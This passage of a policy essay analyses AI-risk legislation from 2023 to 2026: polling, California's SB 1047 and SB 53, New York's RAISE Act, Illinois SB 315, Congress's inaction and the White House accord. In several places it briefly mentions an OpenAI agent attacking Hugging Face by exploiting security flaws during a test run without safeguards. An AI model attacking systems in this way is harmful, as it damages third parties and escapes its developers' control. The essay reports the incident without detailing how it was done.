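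The 2025 figure comes from Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs*. At first sight, belief rose by four points between the last two polls. The margins of error were 1.5 points for the August 2025 poll, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), and 2 points for the October 2026 poll. The margin for the difference is therefore about

√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5

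points, which would make the rise statistically significant. But the first poll's figure covers all adults and the second covers only registered voters. CNA reports that when Reuters compared voters with voters, the share was roughly the same in both polls.

Over the same period, AI became a higher priority for the public. In Boudreau's survey, the share of people who named it as a policy priority more than doubled in nine months, to 16%. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only people who think AI could endanger humanity name it as a priority. Then

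share who prioritise AI = share who believe × share of believers who prioritise it

If 62% believe AI is dangerous throughout, the share of them who put AI first must have risen from under 13% to about 26%. The real figures will differ, because these are separate polls and many people who put AI first are thinking of jobs or electricity bills. But the share of people who put AI first can double without anyone new coming to believe that AI is dangerous.

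News can produce this result by reminding people of a worry they already had. Someone who decided in 2023 that AI might end badly may not have thought about it again until an AI agent attacked a company. The question also doesn't measure whether people who already agreed with it grew more afraid. Some people may also have become more worried while others became less worried, leaving the total unchanged.

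Voters' opposition to letting AI choose military targets did grow between the same two polls. A broad question about humanity's future may be a poor way to detect changes in opinion.

Concern about AI could also outlast its salience. If attention falls as Downs predicts, the six in ten Americans who believe that AI could endanger humanity may go on believing it while they turn to other problems. Attention could then rise faster after the next incident than it did the first time, because the public would already believe in the danger.

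### Whether knowledge keeps up with attention

Attention gives officials a reason to learn about AI, and hearings give them an opportunity, but the facts they need keep changing. A hypothetical legislator in 2023 knows three of the ten facts that an AI bill requires. By 2026 she knows eight, but a new bill requires 20, so she now lacks 12 facts instead of seven.

Some of what a policymaker learned about AI in 2023 would still be useful, such as how developers train language models. But a briefing on chatbots that year would not have prepared her for the Hugging Face attack. To judge a bill about the attack, she would need to know that AI agents can find and exploit security flaws, and that a developer may leave safeguards off during a test. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards.

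More hearings don't guarantee better information. According to Stanford HAI, academics' share of witnesses at AI hearings fell from 25% in the 2023–24 Congress to 15% in 2025, while industry's share rose from 27% to 37%. Company witnesses may know more about the newest models, but they have an interest in what Congress does. A hearing can also leave a mistake uncorrected if all the participants share it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines this problem in the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024.

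No survey has given legislators the same factual test in different years, and officials' ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute, so nobody can say for certain whether the gap has widened.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack suggests that policymakers' attention grows faster than their knowledge. House members introduced bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure. About seven weeks after the disclosure, Hawley sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions about what had happened and how the company had responded, and gave it until 1 October to answer.

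## When attention and understanding produce law

By the midterm elections of November 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. Congress and the British Parliament had passed none, although politicians in both were discussing the same risks. Comparing these cases gives some idea of what turns attention into law, but there are only five of them. Nobody tested what the legislators knew, so their understanding has to be inferred from who drafted a bill, which experts they consulted and whether anyone checked that the rules could work.

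### California's veto and its second attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047 by a large majority. The bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. Few state technology bills have attracted so much attention. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed it, while Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors supported it. Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the US House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

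Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. This objection was technically fair but probably wasn't the main reason for the veto, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

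SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. They must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law has no shutdown requirement. Wiener drew on a report by academics whom Newsom had asked for advice, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Legislators had better advice in 2025 and faced a less united industry, but we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The weaker duties alone may explain why SB 53 became law when SB 1047 did not.

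Newsom has since gone further. LaCasse reports that in September 2026 he signed SB 813, under which the state will designate outside organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither includes the "kill switch" from SB 1047.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, its main author in the state assembly, has a master's degree in computer science. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislative leaders promised to amend it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that Hochul obtained lower penalties, a new oversight office and a $500 million revenue threshold to match California's. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) reports that she and the leaders used California's SB 53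 as their framework.

The amendments weakened parts of the law but lowered the number of casualties that qualifies as critical harm. The version signed in December defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version reduced the number of people to more than 50, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

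Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law follows the other two states' laws but adds annual audits by an outside firm. The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

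The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said legislators had looked into whether any firms could do such audits. He consulted the House's lawyers, a working group of lawmakers did research, and they concluded that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could. Later amendments clarified what qualifications auditors would need and what an audit should cover. This is the clearest evidence in any of the three states that legislators checked a practical assumption before voting. But a firm that is good at checking paperwork may not be able to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

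Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, says in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan. A company could follow a poor plan and still release a dangerous model.

New York and Illinois borrowed from California, so the three laws are closer to one repeated success than to three independent ones. Copying also reduces how much a legislature needs to know. Illinois could concentrate on the audits because it started from definitions that two other states had already debated.

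### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House passed a huge tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Some members who voted for the bill didn't know the moratorium was in it, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, who admitted this afterwards. Over the next few weeks state officials and child-safety campaigners attacked the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

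The House passed the clause, and less than six weeks later the Senate rejected it almost unanimously, though the same party controlled both chambers. The reversal fits Culpepper's argument that business loses power as public attention to an issue rises, and it suggests that a knowledge gap can be as simple as not having read the bill. But senators might have rejected the clause even without the publicity, and the tally exaggerates their opposition. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

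People also agree more easily on stopping something than on what to do instead, so the senators who opposed the moratorium might not all support the same law.

A second White House attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said that "an executive order can't block states". Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order.

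### Why Congress had not acted by the midterms

In September 2026 Congress had more reason to act than ever. OpenAI's agent had attacked Hugging Face in July, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about extinction, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety rules, so industry opposition alone can't explain why nothing passed. Developers may, however, have wanted a federal law partly because it could replace stricter state ones.

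In the Senate, the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would make developers show they were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the bill would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test developers' products. The negotiators were also discussing whether the government should have to go to court to block a model's release.

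In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and an available proposal, but not enough political willingness. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a new law. The House had one week left before its election break, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI legislation could not be rushed. Because the speaker largely controls which bills reach the floor, Johnson could stop a bill without persuading other members to oppose it.

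A law needs the agreement of many people and bodies in Congress, which political scientists call veto points. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. A single senator can also block an attempt to pass a bill without the normal procedure. On 16 September, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked such an attempt for a bill from John Kennedy of Louisiana that would have required a kill switch in advanced AI models.

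Politicians also feared that regulating American AI developers would help China. The administration used competition with China to justify overriding state laws, and Thune felt he had to promise that new guardrails would not harm America's position in "the AI race". But fear of China also makes it easier to restrict what American companies sell to Chinese ones. In November, a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia increased criticism of how the administration had policed chip sales to China. Members of both parties then tried to add tighter export controls to the annual defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions.

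The elections removed some of these obstacles. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto from Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

Some senators are already using their influence to speed up work on AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, withheld his endorsement in the party's leadership contest while he pressed both candidates for a "day one plan" on AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He wants a special committee, but Cruz says that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". Cruz does hope the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. As of 1 December,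 Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI.

### Britain as a test

If Congress failed mainly because of its many veto points, Britain should have found it easier to legislate. A British government with a secure majority can pass most of what it wants, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 had one. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The government had its own experts in the AI Security Institute, and more than 110 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding regulation.

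Yet the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Guardian had reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying legislation to stay in step with the Trump administration.

Even if all 110 supporters were MPs, they would make up only 17% of the House of Commons, and some of them sit in the Lords. They had also only signed a statement, which is much easier for a Labour MP than voting against her own government.

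Even determined parliamentarians in Britain can do little if ministers disagree, because the government is the most important of the country's few veto points. In a 2025 dispute over copyright, for example, the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they used. The government used its Commons majority to reject the requirement each time, and the peers eventually gave way.

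This explanation is incomplete because nobody outside the government knows how ministers weighed the options. They may have decided that voluntary testing worked well enough, or that a law would drive away investment, so their inaction doesn't show that they were inattentive or uninformed.

### How AI becomes a partisan issue

The near-unanimous vote in Illinois in 2026 raises the question of why only some AI bills divide the parties. Jacobson and colleagues studied the debates over four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022.

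| Law | Main issue in the debate | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, algorithms that advise on releasing defendants before trial | Transparency, after an argument about racial bias | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019 and 2021, AI in hiring | Notice and consent, then reports on applicants' race | Both parties in favour, then some Republicans against |
| Colorado 2021, algorithms in insurance | Racial discrimination | Party line |
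| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Accuracy, bias and use in schools | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the algorithms were free of bias. Some opponents denied that racial bias existed, and others called it speculative. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued that nobody could see how much weight the algorithms gave each factor. The final version required only that the tools be open to public inspection, and every legislator who voted supported it.

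In 2019, both parties in Illinois agreed that employers should tell applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose people for in-person interviews. The amendment contained no penalties, and one Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of his colleagues voted against it.

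Racial bias and reporting duties seem to have divided legislators because they revived old arguments about race and about how much government should require of business. Transparency was newer, and neither party had a fixed position on it. The researchers' survey of state legislators shows a similar pattern. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, the figures were 53% and 48%.

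Which groups got involved also mattered. Ten insurance associations opposed Colorado's 2021 insurance bill, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. That bill won some Republican votes even though it was stricter than the insurance law, pausing purchases by police and schools. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill because algorithms that let more defendants go home without bail threatened its members' business. Listening to business can therefore lead Republicans to support regulation.

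Bills on catastrophic risk have so far benefited from being new and from AI companies' support. Illinois Republicans accepted annual audits, which might have divided the parties if OpenAI and Anthropic had opposed them. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) notes that each of the main Senate bills it discussed had co-sponsors from both parties. One of those bills, from Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would require developers to give the Energy Department information about frontier models before deploying them.

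That agreement may not last. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a light rule to avoid a stricter one and Democrats accept it as a first step. Wisor already describes SB 315 as a step towards having outsiders judge whether models are ready for release. The parties may divide if a state proposes to give someone the power to block a model's release.

### What the election money bought

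Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, received much of its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, got half of its donations from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

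| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |

The success rates are weak evidence of either network's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of the candidates it backed also don't share its aims. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, called for federal guardrails, and Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, endorsed state AI regulations after the network had spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him.

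The most direct contest was the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, the RAISE Act's author, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost despite the larger spending on his side. The attack may have helped him at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that Bores was far from the front of the race when Leading the Future singled him out, and that the attention boosted his campaign.

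Campaign spending could still influence legislators it didn't target. A state politician who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't show up in any election result. But other results give legislators less reason to fear the spending. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the US House with Public First's support. Leading the Future and an allied group spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in strongly Republican South Carolina, and she lost.

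Both networks largely stayed out of the general elections, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Their spending was also small compared with Musk's, which was more than $445 million across all his causes.

Like lobbying, election spending is more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman hinted at this after the election when he said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

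### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the elections, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

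The accord's promises resemble parts of the Illinois law, but the Illinois attorney general can seek a fine from a company that breaks the law, while a company can leave the accord whenever it becomes inconvenient. The companies that most need a rule are also the ones with the strongest reason to break a promise, such as a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

The accord let Trump respond to public alarm without giving up his opposition to regulation. It may also have eased the pressure on Congress, because members could tell voters that the companies had agreed to outside checks. There is no direct evidence that it did, and Congress was already unlikely to act before the elections. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. Unlike Trump, he wanted a federal statute, but there was still none three years later.

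Voluntary rules can become the basis for binding ones. Several developers published safety plans before California made them compulsory, which gave legislators something to copy and made it harder for companies to claim that they could not comply. For the accord to work this way, outsiders would need to see what the auditors find. The administration's earlier voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models is a discouraging precedent. LaCasse reports that the White House shared the scheme's outline with a few companies in August but did not publish the details, and that a non-profit sued to obtain them.

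### Does public alarm produce bad law?

Paul objected to Kennedy's kill switch bill because he thought Congress should understand AI better before it imposed such a broad duty. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy replied that another study would mean more delay.

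New York's AI warning bill is a better example of a flawed bill. In 2024 Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators. Two of them then introduced a bill to make every generative AI service warn users that its answers might be wrong, and the legislature passed it almost unanimously in 2026. Governor Hochul vetoed it in November because she thought it would also cover fiction and art, which are not meant to be accurate, and might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

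Hochul's decision followed lobbying by trade groups that represent OpenAI and Meta, so she may have had other reasons. But the problem she described is real. Legislators had about two years between the incident and the vote, so haste didn't cause the problem, and extra time helps only if someone uses it to test the wording.

The frontier AI laws weren't hasty either. Newsom signed SB 53 more than a year and a half after Wiener introduced SB 1047. New York took nine months to settle the RAISE Act's final text after the legislature first passed it, and Illinois gave companies until 2028 to comply with SB 315. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced bills quickly but passed none of them. The veto points that frustrate supporters of regulation also stop badly drafted bills.

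It is more plausible that these laws are symbolic. Companies write the plans they have to follow, and the largest fine in Illinois is $3 million for a repeated violation. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law fully covers, and 0.006% for one with $50 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's federal bill allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

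Even a weak law can create habits and records that a stronger law could build on later. It can also lead voters to believe that legislators have solved the problem. It is too early to know which will happen, because New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's in January 2028.

Legislators who worry about acting too early can put an end date in the law. The June draft would have ended its audit rules after three years unless Congress renewed them. An end date forces a review, but it also means a company that dislikes the rules only has to block their renewal.

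### Which of the four predictions hold

The first section gave four predictions, one for each combination of high or low salience and high or low knowledge. The table compares the cases with these predictions. Placing a case takes some judgement, because nobody measured how closely voters followed most of these bills.

| Salience and knowledge | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
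| Both low | Neglect | Little from these cases | The House passed the moratorium, which some members hadn't noticed |
| Low salience, high knowledge | Industry or specialists shape the rules | Idaho's law; much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Colorado's insurance law; Britain has no statute |
| High salience, low knowledge | Hasty or symbolic law | New York's bill on warnings; the White House accord | Hochul's veto; Congress passed nothing |
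| Both high | Workable regulation | SB 315, in part | Newsom's veto of SB 1047 |

The best-supported prediction is that industry and specialists shape the rules when few voters are watching. People who follow AI came to know the three frontier AI laws well, but there is little sign that many voters knew about them. Academics, safety groups and developers influenced the laws' contents, and the version that developers could accept became law after the stricter SB 1047 had failed. But industry doesn't always win. Colorado's Democrats passed the insurance law over the insurers' objections. Broadband Breakfast reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

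It is wrong to predict that policymakers will neglect AI when someone slips a measure on it into a bill that has to pass. The moratorium nearly gave companies ten years of what they wanted, as McCarty's model would predict.

Alarmed policymakers with limited knowledge have produced hasty bills and a symbolic agreement, but no hasty federal law. That part of the table needs correcting, because a legislature that is eager to act may not be able to.

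The prediction of workable regulation remains the least certain. SB 315 names a duty, lets the attorney general enforce it and draws on some research into whether auditors exist. But its supporters included the companies it regulates, so it doesn't show that attentive, well-informed legislators can overcome determined opposition. SB 1047 was a harder test, and the governor vetoed it.

The table also leaves out who can block a bill. Legislators passed SB 1047 and New York's warnings bill by large majorities, but governors stopped both. British ministers stopped their own bill by not introducing it. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will test how much this power matters, because many of its members want to regulate AI, several have written AI laws before, and Trump can still veto what they pass.
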